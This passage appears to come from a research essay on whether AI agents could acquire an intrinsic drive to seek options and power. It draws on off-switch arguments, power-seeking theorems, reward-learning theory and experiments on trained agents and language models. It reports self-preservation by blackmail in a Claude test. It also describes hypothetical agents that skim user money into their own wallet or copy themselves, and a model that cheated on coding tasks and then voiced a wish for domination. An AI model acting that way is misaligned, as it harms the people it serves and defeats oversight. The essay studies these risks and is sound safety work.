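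By the same arithmetic, when nobody is going to switch the robot off, $q$ is zero and the robot loses any reward it gives up to disable the switch. It would therefore decline useless control in the useless-option test. LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers can add safeguards to its objective. Finishing the task and adding safeguards both work by removing the robot's incentive to disable the switch.

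Russell's example is therefore a reply to the claim that AI systems will resist people only if they have evolved drives. It doesn't show whether training could give a system a liking for control that remains when the incentive is gone. Zador and LeCun's argument doesn't rule this out, because a liking for control could arise in ways other than natural selection.

A more recent essay from Human Progress extends the sceptical case by comparing AI development to the domestication of animals, because developers decide which systems survive and select for obedience. It also points out that a chess program never resists being switched off, even just before checkmate. The essay recommends giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running, with a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to zero. Such a rule removes the incentive to resist if the system encounters it during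 training. But a habit of resisting that the system picked up elsewhere would weaken only if it resisted during training and lost reward.

The essay grants that the situation would be different if AI systems copied themselves and competed without human supervision, because natural selection would then favour systems that were hard to switch off. It also concedes that today's language models can scheme like people because they learned from what people wrote.

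### Learning from human text

Language models, unlike pigeons and rats, can acquire human habits by learning to predict text. Before any reward training, they learn to predict enormous amounts of it, much of it by or about people who want independence, money and influence. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI system trained to imitate people may take on human drives such as self-preservation. They propose building systems that explain the world instead of acting in it to imitate or please people.

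The argument from animals to AI depends on whether people's liking for choice is inborn or learned, and on whether AI training resembles learning in a brain. Neither matters if AI systems pick up the liking by imitating text in which it appears. Experiments on pigeons are then almost irrelevant, and even the human experiments matter less than how people write about choice. People also write about the relief of letting someone else decide.

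Anthropic's "persona selection model", published in February 2026, describes how a human trait could end up in an AI assistant. As a network learns to predict text, it learns to imitate many characters, real and fictional. Later training selects one of these, the assistant, and refines it. Rewarding the assistant for an action therefore also makes it more like a character who would act that way. In Anthropic's example, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also expressed a desire for world domination. This wider change did not occur when the instructions asked the model to cheat, because cheating on request is not a sign of bad character.

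A taste for options could spread in the same way. If training rewards an assistant for securing extra permissions where they are useful, the assistant may become more like a person who enjoys being in charge and who might want permissions that serve no purpose. This mechanism would differ from the inflated value estimates described in earlier sections. Anthropic leaves open how much of a model's behaviour its account explains.

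In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily language models adopt a preference they read about. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people would rather have 11 Tenits than 12 Tanas. Each model then chose between a sure payment and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. In other sessions, they told the models that people preferred Tanas.

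When the sure payment was 10, so that favouring a currency cost nothing, 37.5% of the simulated participants took it only when it was in the currency people liked. When the payment was 5, 17.0% did. Some of the participants the models simulated therefore gave up half the expected money to follow a preference that the prompt had attributed to other people.

The models also copied behaviour that revealed no preference for either currency. In a second study, the prompt said only that people would rather have 12 Tenits than 11 Tanas, as anyone who valued the two equally would. The effect was about as large. GPT-4o's written answers always inferred that people preferred the currency they had taken.

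A third study gave the models a description of an invented experiment in which people either avoided losses or sought gains. The models shifted towards the described behaviour by about the same amount whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583. A fourth gave the models summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. GPT-4o weighted losses 1.79 times as much as gains after a summary that put the human figure at 1.96, and 1.04 times as much after one that put it at 1.07. A model that had just read about the human choice premium might show one for the same reason.

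### A drive or a copied manner

The experiments by Yechiam and Tarabeih didn't involve options, and the preference came from the prompt, not from training. But they show that copying a preference can look like intrinsic value, since a model that accepts 5 Tenits instead of a lottery worth 10 gives up value for something that earns it nothing.

When the prompt described the opposite preference, the models favoured the other currency, which shows that they were copying. Someone who really likes having a choice would not stop liking it after reading that most people prefer to have things assigned. An experimenter could therefore run the useless-option test on a language model with three prompts: one describing people who love choice, one describing people who avoid it, and one that doesn't mention the subject. If the model's choices follow the description, it is copying. A premium that stays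 the same across all three prompts would be better evidence of a drive.

The prompt with no description matters most, because it would show what the model had absorbed in training. Yechiam and Tarabeih included a comparable condition for loss aversion. Without a research summary in the prompt, GPT-4o weighted losses only 1.09 times as much as gains, and Qwen2.5 leaned slightly towards seeking gains. Loss aversion is among the best-known findings in behavioural economics, so both models' training data very likely described it many times. Training on descriptions of a human tendency evidently doesn't always make it a model's default, although later training may have weakened the tendency here.

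When GPT-4o judged all the lotteries together, the description of human behaviour affected its answer only where gain and loss were equal, so copying people did not reduce its expected winnings. A habit this sensitive to presentation would be easier to remove than the preferences in the choice experiments, where people kept picking the free option even after dozens of trials in which it earned them less. But GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 are old models, and newer ones may copy less or have firmer preferences.

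Human Progress treats similar behaviour as role-play. In one test, Claude had access to a fictional company's email and learned that an executive planned to replace it. Claude threatened to reveal the executive's affair unless the plan was cancelled. The essay argues that the story made blackmail such an obvious next step that a model skilled at continuing stories was likely to produce it. A different story would have led to different behaviour, so the threat is weak evidence of a lasting wish to survive.

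A drive is harder to distinguish from a role when the role is permanent. Developers train an assistant to be the same character in every conversation. If that character likes having options, it will seek them across many tasks and may give up something else to get them, whether or not the same network would do so as a different character. A penalty for drifting from a reference model could then preserve the habit during later reward training.

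A copied habit can also do the same damage as a drive while it lasts. The essay denies that current models have stable motives, but it advises against giving them unrestricted access to email and bank accounts, because a model that is only imitating a schemer can still send emails or transfer money.

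## Breadth of training and the cost of a useless drive

A system that copied no liking for power from human text might still acquire one from its training tasks. Alex Turner's argument for this concerns AI agents, systems that act over many steps with little supervision, and it has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably on their own.
2. This process strengthens whatever behaviour gets tasks done, and makes it more general.
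3. Many tasks involve gaining power.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by gaining power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce power-seeking actions again and again.
6. The reinforced circuits will give priority to gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit.

Circuits here are parts of a network that together produce some piece of behaviour. Turner concludes that the AI will seek power for itself when it can. In one version of the argument, Turner calls the last premise and this conclusion likely, and in another gives them "a decent chance". The weaker wording is easier to defend because the other premises do not show that the AI will come to value a useful means intrinsically.

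That step depends on Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and does not usually become the agent's main goal. An agent rewarded for picking up rubbish, for example, gets stronger circuits for recognising rubbish, going to it and putting it away. On a task that needs extra computing time, an agent that buys the time because the task needs it and an agent that buys time whenever it can will take the same action and earn the same reward, so training strengthens both habits equally. Turner notes that ordinary supervision has this problem whether it scores an agent's results or its way of working, and hopes for training signals based on a network's internal activity instead.

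In Turner's milder examples, an agent reserves more computing time than its experiments need, "just in case", negotiates so aggressively that it spoils future deals, or moves a little of the money it makes for its user into its own Bitcoin wallet. Apart from the wallet, each decision could be an honest mistake, and the drive would appear only as a bias across many decisions. In a more dangerous example, the agent copies itself to other computers in case something happens to the original, and reasons that this small expense will help it serve its user. Turner compares this to how people find good reasons for what they already want. An AI could behave like this while caring about people, and without any long-term plan.

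The argument has the same structure as Turner's explanation of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and echo their opinions. Developers reward answers that people approve of, and flattery often wins approval, so training reinforces flattery. The parallel makes it more plausible that training reinforces a means that often works, but it gives less support to the last premise, because a chatbot may flatter only where it has learned that people like flattery.

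Turner also makes two predictions about AI agents built within three years. They should be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals. They should also seek power in situations unlike their training, in ways that do not seem part of a larger plan. Turner admits the predictions are vague, but would count their failure as some evidence against the argument.

### Prudence or a drive

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that both predictions already seemed true and that neither required an intrinsic drive. An agent that handles unpredictable tasks for a huge number of users should keep some savings and buy some spare computing time, even if it cannot predict how it will use them. People have good reason to buy insurance even though most policies never pay out. An agent that gave up whenever its hardware failed or prices rose a little would be useless.

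Gwern also doubted that it matters whether a small circuit seeks power for its own sake. At some level, every agent has to stop deliberating and act. A muscle contracts when a nerve stimulates it, whatever the purpose, and the movement is still a means to an end.

Another reader passed on Turner's answer, which was that the agent as a whole has the desire, and its circuits are not small agents with desires of their own. The circuits seek power directly, not because a larger plan requires it. Gwern did not understand this answer, and the exchange ended there.

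The two accounts make different predictions in the useless-option test. Suppose an agent has good evidence that its task will end in an hour, that nothing will fail before then, and that any spare computing time will disappear when the task ends. An agent that acquires spare computing time as insurance, for Gwern's reasons, should stop acquiring it. An agent with the drive that Turner describes should continue as long as what it gives up is worth less than its choice premium.

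The difference is less clear if prudence has become automatic, because the first agent may then continue too. Further training would not separate the two agents either, because Turner's drive is itself a product of reinforcement. Training that penalised useless purchases should weaken it just as it would weaken an automatic habit. For predicting behaviour, it therefore matters more whether training penalises such purchases enough to remove the tendency than what we call it.

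### What the optimal-policy theorem proves

Work by Turner and colleagues on optimal policies gives some mathematical support to the premise that many tasks involve gaining power. In a simple case, an agent must go through one of two doors and then stay forever in a room behind it. The left door leads to one room, and the right door to a choice of three. The four rooms have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the agent cares only about the long run. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards to the rooms. The best room is behind the right door in 18 of them, so the right door is optimal in three-quarters of cases.

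To define "most reward functions" in the theorem, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many arrangements favour each action. Suppose one action opens up a set of possible futures that contains a relabelled copy of everything a second action opens up, and the agent can reach those futures in no other way. Then at least as many arrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

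One version of the result holds however much the agent discounts future reward, but few environments have the exact symmetry it needs. Another version covers agents that maximise their average reward in the long run, and compares only the situations where they can end up. In Pac-Man, for example, a player that runs into a ghost gets a single game-over screen, while a player that survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

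"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as the average reward that an optimal agent could get from there, across a range of reward functions. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the left door gives a power of 1/2, and the right door gives 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers. More power is not always better, though, and the paper also describes an environment where seeking it is a detour under most reward functions.

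None of this shows that an agent would value options for their own sake. The reward depends only on which room the agent reaches, not on how many rooms it can choose from. When the best room is behind the left door, the optimal agent goes left and gives up the other three, whereas an agent that valued options enough would still go right.

Few trained systems are optimal, and the theorem covers only environments with a finite number of states. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the work to other ways of making decisions, from optimal to random. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading. But the extension concerns the behaviour that follows from an agent's goals, and does not show that training would make power one of those goals.

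### From possible goals to trained agents

Developers do not choose an agent's goals by rearranging rewards at random. Thorstad objects that we can therefore infer little about what an agent will do from the number of arrangements that favour an action, because an agent acts on the values it has. For example, someone might assign a value of 1 to helping an old woman across the street and −100 to robbing her. If the two values were swapped, this person would become a robber, but that does not mean they came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of arrangements that favour crime but hardly changes the chance that the person will commit a crime.

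Thorstad also imagines replacing an agent's shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might do nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal under most reward functions. If real agents would behave that way, designers could easily make them harmless. But if agents would realise that Dreamland's states are all much the same, the number of available states is a poor guide to their behaviour, including whether they would avoid shutdown.

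In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the case that AI agents will seek power. In Tarsney's model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or make them more likely. If one path allows everything that another allows and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take the first. The agent may even accept some risk of a bad outcome to take that path, although it values the extra options only as a means to its goals.

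But many paths cannot be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. On one path, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. On another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. The table shows the expected value of each path for two kinds of agent.

| Agent's values | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
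|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, the others worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, the others worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. We cannot say which an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power avoids this problem. Predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. Reserving some spare computing time gives an agent far less power than that.

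Tarsney also briefly considers agents that like or dislike power in itself. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, an intrinsic aversion to power is as likely as an intrinsic attraction. To expect an attraction, we need a reason to think training produces it, and Turner's six premises are meant to provide one.

Turner expects broad training to reinforce power-seeking, but Thorstad expects experience of more environments to leave fewer ways for a system's goals to go wrong, as it does in people.

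### A model of waste

Either of them could be right, depending on how often the added tasks include useless options. Suppose an agent has a blanket drive that makes it take extra options everywhere. The drive adds 0.05 to its reward on tasks where options help, and subtracts 0.02 on tasks where they do not. If a share $u$ of the tasks are of the second kind, the drive changes the agent's average reward by

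$$0.05(1-u) - 0.02u = 0.05 - 0.07u.$$

This is positive until $u$ reaches $0.05/0.07$, or about 71%. The numbers are only illustrative, but a drive to seek options can evidently be a net benefit even when options are useless on most tasks.

A selective agent takes extra options only where they help. It gains $0.05(1-u)$, which is $0.02u$ more than the blanket drive, so it does better whenever extra options are useless in some cases.

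| Share of tasks where options are useless | Gain from a blanket drive | Gain from selective option-seeking | Advantage of being selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| 71% | about 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 90% | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.018 |

The last column shows the pressure on the agent to become selective, which is weakest where useless options are rare. An agent trained mostly on tasks that reward gaining resources could therefore keep a blanket drive to seek options for a long time, even though a better policy exists.

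The size of the loss from a useless option matters as much as its frequency. If the loss were 0.20 instead of 0.02, the blanket drive would stop being beneficial overall once useless cases passed 20% of tasks. Training therefore removes very wasteful behavior more readily than slightly wasteful behavior. If a drive survives, it is likely to have a small choice premium, as in the mild examples where Turner's agent reserves a little too much computing time.

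### When training finds the selective policy

A selective policy gets more reward, but training will not necessarily produce one. The data must include tasks on which options are useless. If every task rewards the agent for securing more resources, $u$ is zero and the tasks don't favour a selective agent over one with a blanket drive, even if there are a million of them and the training looks broad.

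The reduction in reward must also be large enough to stand out from the noise. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent succeeds about half the time. If the agent takes a useless option in 5,000 attempts and doesn't take it in another 5,000, a true difference of 0.02 between the two success rates will be about twice its standard error. A difference of 0.002 would need 500,000 attempts of each kind to stand out as clearly.

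Finally, the agent needs a way to recognise the useless cases. Suppose it has a cue that correctly identifies both kinds of task with probability $c$. Following the cue avoids a cost of 0.02 when it correctly marks an option as useless, but loses a gain of 0.05 when it mistakenly does so. The cue therefore earns more than the blanket drive only if

$$0.02\,u\,c > 0.05\,(1-u)(1-c).$$

When half the tasks have useless options, following the cue beats taking every option only if the cue is right more than 71% of the time. When a fifth of the tasks have useless options, the cue must be right more than 91% of the time. Below these thresholds, the waste is reasonable insurance, as Gwern suggested, and the agent does not need an intrinsic liking for options to take them all.

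Language models can often find good cues, because their instructions describe the task in words. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When Thorstad suggested infecting every living person with tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and said its goal would be to reduce suffering. The model evidently recognised an unacceptable means when someone described it, but this is weaker evidence about how a model would act after long training that had repeatedly rewarded a less shocking means, such as acquiring spare resources.

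Broad training is therefore most likely to remove a useless drive if it includes many cases where extra options are available, the system can tell they are useless, and pursuing them lowers the reward. One way to create such cases is to include shortcuts that are permitted but useless.

### What waste costs animals and AI agents

An animal that detours to a second feeding place it doesn't need loses time and energy, and may expose itself to predators, whether or not anyone measures these losses. An AI agent, by contrast, loses reward only for what its designers decide to penalize. Its extra computing time may be expensive for the company that runs it and still have no effect on its reward.

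If the agent faces no penalty for useless options, the blanket drive in the model never becomes a disadvantage, however common useless cases are. In this respect, a useless drive should survive more easily in AI training than in nature.

But extra options are probably useless more often in AI training than in an animal's life. An animal does not know what it will need next week, so a second feeding place may prove valuable even if it brings no food today, and an animal that loses its only source of food may die. Many training tasks end after a limited time and the next one starts afresh, so the agent loses whatever it has saved. In the model, animals have a low $u$ and gain a lot when options help, which favours a general liking for options. Surroundings that reset after each task would favour that liking less.

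AI agents that keep money, accounts or memory from one task to the next are in a situation closer to the animal's. An option that looks useless now may help them later, so they encounter fewer truly useless options from which they could learn to be selective.

### When the reward includes the means

The model of waste assumes that the reward correctly measures how well the agent did. But developers often train a reward function on people's choices, and the function can pick up those people's ideas about how to reach a goal as well as the goal itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a slight confusion of means with goals can have very bad results.

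Their example has three states. The agent begins in a common state, where the reward is 0 and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. Leaving takes it to the means, where the reward is −1. From there it can go on to the end, where the reward is $M$, and then back to the common state. It can also stay at the means indefinitely.

With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/50$, a full cycle takes 52 steps on average, 50 of them in the common state. It earns $20 - 1 = 19$, or about 0.37 per step. Suppose a learned proxy for the true reward function gives 1 at the means instead of −1. Under the proxy, the full cycle earns 21, or about 0.40 per step, but staying at the means earns 1 per step.

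| What the agent does | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the full cycle | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Stays at the means | 1.00 | −1.00 |

An agent that maximises the proxy will stay at the means, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. A much smaller mistake in the proxy would do the same harm. Marklund and colleagues derive the exact condition in a longer version of the paper. With these numbers, the agent stays once the proxy reward at the means exceeds 0.39, about 2% of the reward at the end. The longer the agent has to wait in the common state, the lower this threshold becomes.

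Their theorem treats the proxy as a mixture of reward and value,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V,$$

where $r$ is the true reward function, $V$ is the value function for the best policy, and $\beta$ measures how far the proxy confuses the two. For any fixed $\beta$ above zero, however small, the best policy under the proxy earns −1 per step if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The means is valuable because the end comes next. In the example, its value is 18.3 higher than that of the common state, while the end's is 19.6 higher. A $\beta$ of about 7% is therefore enough to keep the agent at the means.

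The harm comes from rewarding the agent for every step it spends there. A shaping reward like the one described in the previous section would not do this, because leaving would cancel the reward for arriving.

### How human means enter the reward

Marklund and colleagues are mainly concerned with how reward functions absorb things that people want only as a means to something else, and they do not study the human taste for options. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. An assistant that sees only her choice cannot tell which is true, and may keep serving vegetables when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

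In a common method of reward learning, people compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour. The method assumes they prefer the stretch with more reward, but people may also consider how well placed the agent is at the end. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way, and each comparison covers a single move, then with unlimited data the learned reward function matches the value function, apart from a constant. Longer stretches produce a mixture of reward and value, which can still lead the agent to choose badly.

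A human taste for options could enter AI training through a reward function learned from people's preferences. A person may prefer behaviour that leaves an agent with more possible moves, because more moves usually lead to better results. The learned function would then reward having moves available. An agent trained on it could come to value options beyond their use in the task. Tasks with useless options would no longer correct this, because the agent would still be rewarded for having them.

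This route requires only that people usually find options useful, not that they value them intrinsically. Its effect depends on whose options people have in mind when they make the comparisons. Someone who judges an assistant's answers may prefer those that leave the user more choices, and rewarding that preference would not teach the assistant to keep options for itself.

The trap arises in environments where the agent cannot often visit the most rewarding states but can linger in valuable states that are not rewarding in themselves. Options can easily create these conditions, because an agent can often keep its options open indefinitely, while using one may close off the others. If the learned reward function rewards the agent for every step on which it has options, it may collect them and never use them.

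Something similar happened in an experiment that Marklund and colleagues describe, in which researchers trained agents on Atari games with reward functions learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must use a ladder on its way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward function rewarded it for getting that far. Hand-written rewards can fail in the same way. In another experiment, an agent steering a bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to its destination, and it learned to circle the destination without ever arriving.

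Marklund and colleagues also suggest that people's wish to shut down an AI system could perversely lead it to avoid shutdown. People who want the system to shut down will approve of steps in that direction, and the learned reward function may reward those steps. The system could then stay on to keep collecting the reward.

The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think real reward functions are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. The example also assumes the agent collects reward at every step, indefinitely. A chatbot that gets a single score for a finished answer cannot earn more by spending longer on a means to that answer. Rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, do not depend on human comparisons. The risk is greater for long-running agents if a learned reward function scores their intermediate steps,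 since an agent could then earn more by prolonging its preparations than by finishing the task.

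## Laboratory tests on trained agents

An agent can also spend more time than it needs to on a means that its reward function never rewards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent opened a chest by touching it while holding a key, which used up the key. It earned a reward for each chest it opened but not for picking up keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful.

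The researchers then moved the agent, without further training, to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. A corner of the screen displayed the keys it was carrying, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those pictures instead of opening the remaining chests.

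### Why the agent kept collecting keys

This is the closest laboratory case of an agent pursuing a means after it stops being useful. A key is a simple option because it lets the agent open the next chest it meets, but a spare key adds nothing. Pursuing spare keys also delayed reward, which training discounted by 0.1% per step. A 20-step detour lowered the value of the next chest by about 2%, and an agent that chased the display could miss some chests entirely.

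That may only be an out-of-date habit, though it looks like intrinsic value. The agent had never encountered a surplus key in training, and taking every key had been a good policy in all of its training mazes. Training it further in the new mazes might have shown the difference, but the researchers did not do this.

The agent's chase after the display also suggests that it was drawn more to the look of keys than to what they made possible. The keys in its inventory already let it open chests, so wanting that ability would not explain the chase. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier target to learn than chests because they gave a more frequent signal. The agent must collect a key before opening each chest, so it collects keys at least as often as it opens chests.

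We also cannot infer the agent's value function from its behaviour. In another of the researchers' games, a coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they made that wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although its value function gave the highest estimates to positions just before the wall. The key collector may likewise have had a policy of fetching keys without overestimating their value.

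### What later work found

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the maze to find out how many surplus-key levels training must include to stop agents from collecting too many keys. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers mixed levels like the test levels into training, at shares from 0.001% to 10%. Standard training kept producing agents that collected too many keys until the share reached about 10%. In a simpler maze, where a mouse looked for cheese that usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

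This fits the previous section's model of waste, in which a blanket drive survives when the cases where it is useless are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a version of this. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still pass as good enough if training stops within a small margin of the best possible average score and the share of levels that expose the wrong goal is no larger than that margin.

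Their remedy is to replay the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. When the training program could calculate that score exactly, the most flexible version of this method worked well at every non-zero share they tried. When the program had to estimate the best score from the agent's own past results, the same method did worse than standard training in the keys maze. An agent is unlikely to reach a high score by luck when there are few chests, so the program had no evidence that the agent could have done better.

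*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a second case of an agent pursuing a means after it stops being useful. In one game, an agent gathers apples and can pick up shields against monsters. A shield and a monster destroy each other on contact, so a long episode can run out of monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples in longer episodes than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem. Experience of situations where the means was useless again corrected the behavior, which one would expect whether the agents had a mistaken habit or a weak drive.

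A habit can survive later training if that training doesn't penalise it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairings, and recorded which it reached first. A single score for each object predicted the more popular one in about 90% of the pairings, so the agents' preferences were fairly coherent even between objects they had never seen together. Agents also kept some attraction to features of their first target after the second stage. The mazes in that stage contained only the new target, so attraction to the old one never reduced an agent's reward. A preference for having options could persist in the same way, though the study tested only preferences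 for colours and shapes.

Language models may learn such associations from text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a maze written in symbols and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves brought it closer to the key. In a third layout, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time.

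Those figures look like a slight preference for keys that mostly disappears when reaching one requires a detour. However, every layout used the same prompt, which explained how keys and doors work, showed an example with both, and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. A model could fetch the key because it follows that instruction too literally. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Calling the object a pebble, or stating that the maze has no doors, would test both explanations.

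### Options that serve the goal

In the game Little Alchemy 2, the player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines two items at a time to make new ones. There are 720 items, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. Some items lead to far more new items than others do. For example, "human" leads to 83 and "alien" to one.

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, gave four language models 500 attempts each and compared them with 29,493 human players. They scored the empowerment of combining items $A$ and $B$ as

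$$E(A,B) = P(A \text{ and } B \text{ combine}) \times \sum_i P(\text{result is } i)\,E_i,$$

where $E_i$ reflects how many new items $i$ can help to make. If we set $E_i$ to the number of further items, a combination with an even chance of producing "human" scores 41.5, and one certain to produce "alien" scores 1. The researchers then estimated how strongly this score influenced each player's choices.

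| Player | Items found, on average | Weight on empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | near zero |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | near zero |
| GPT-4o | 35 | near zero |
| People | 42 | well above zero |
| o1 | 177 | higher than people's |

The table shows skill at using options. o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, need not have a stronger taste for options to produce the results in the last row. The aim of the game is to make as many items as possible, and "human" serves that aim much better than "alien", so a player that cared only about its score would favour "human" too.

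The near-zero weights don't show indifference to options either. Pan and colleagues found a signal inside the larger Llama model that tracked empowerment. It was strongest in the 72nd layer, but the signal that best predicted the model's choice was in the first layer. They suggest that the model chooses before it has computed where each item might lead.

A small change to the game would test whether a player values options for their own sake. On the last move, "human" and "alien" each add one item to the total, and neither can lead to further items. A player that would accept a lower total to finish with "human" would be valuing options it could not use.

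There appears to be no published rerun of the game with newer models. The nearest recent evidence is a study of exploration, *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, chose which experiments to run next. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, yet mostly proposed experiments close to those already listed in the prompt. Removing that list restored exploration. Akke and colleagues conclude that the narrow choices reflected a lack of competence rather than a preference. An experiment on option-seeking needs a similar check, because a model can neglect options it is trying to use.

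### Freedom to set the stakes

Another set of experiments varied how much freedom a model had. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models \$100 and a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time. A player loses 10% of each stake on average at those odds, so it is best to stop at once. The models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games when the stake was fixed at \$10, and in 5% to 72% when they could stake anything from \$5 to \$100.

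Larger stakes explain some of this, so the researchers ran a control in which three models either had to stake a set maximum or could stake any amount up to it. The models still went bankrupt more often when they could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum. A further experiment gave Llama 3.1 8B one freedom at a time.

| What the model could decide about its stake | Games that ended in bankruptcy |
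|---|---|
| Nothing, with \$70 staked every round | 2% |
| The amount, once, up to \$70 | 5% |
| The amount, every round, up to \$70 | 85% |
| The amount, every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

The harm came from the model being able to choose again after a loss. With a fixed stake, it usually stopped the first time it lost. In a related comparison, it never placed a fixed bet in 44 of 100 games, so some of the difference comes from whether it started playing.

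These results don't show that the models wanted to choose their stakes, because the researchers assigned that freedom and no model could turn it down. With a \$70 maximum, GPT-4o-mini staked about \$15 to \$20 a round for 17 to 20 rounds, an expected loss of roughly \$25 to \$40. It could have been accepting losses to keep choosing its stakes, but it might also have been trying to win back losses, or have taken a prompt about a slot machine as a request to play. An explicit instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed stakes in every model that showed a gap, which suggests that some of the losses came from an unclear aim.

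A second manipulation, in an investment game, invited the models to set their own profit target. This increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, and the models raised their targets during play in nearly half of the games. An instruction to maximise reward had no such effect. The models took more risk when they had a goal of their own, but this manipulation also did not test whether they preferred to have one.

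To test whether a model wants to set its own stakes, an experimenter could let it choose, before playing, between a machine where it sets each stake and one that repeats the stakes from one of its own earlier games, as the computer repeated the monkeys' task orders. Any fee the model would pay to use the first machine would be a choice premium.

### Stated motives and what they predict

Asking the models would be simpler. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings were stable across repeats, with a correlation of 0.88. When a model had to pick one of two tasks and then do it, it tended to pick the one it had rated higher in a separate session.

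The link with performance was weaker. Ratings given before a task correlated at 0.33 with the quality of the work, which accounts for about 11% of the variation in quality. Differences between the tasks could explain much of this correlation. Models gave low ratings to repetitive jobs such as counting to a billion, which no model can finish in one answer, so low ratings and poor results would occur together even if motivation played no part.

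A sentence placed before the task could also change the ratings and the choices. A false promise of a \$1,000 reward made models more likely to pick a task, and telling them their effort was futile led them to avoid it. A preference that shifts this easily is unlikely to be a lasting drive, although people's motivation also depends on what they hear about a task. Discouraging sentences reliably made the models' work worse, but encouraging ones did not reliably improve it.

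In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models are motivated by the outcomes they prefer. Seven newer models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. Their choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94% of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison used the same task twice, once with an outcome the model ranked high and once with one it ranked low. A panel of other models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

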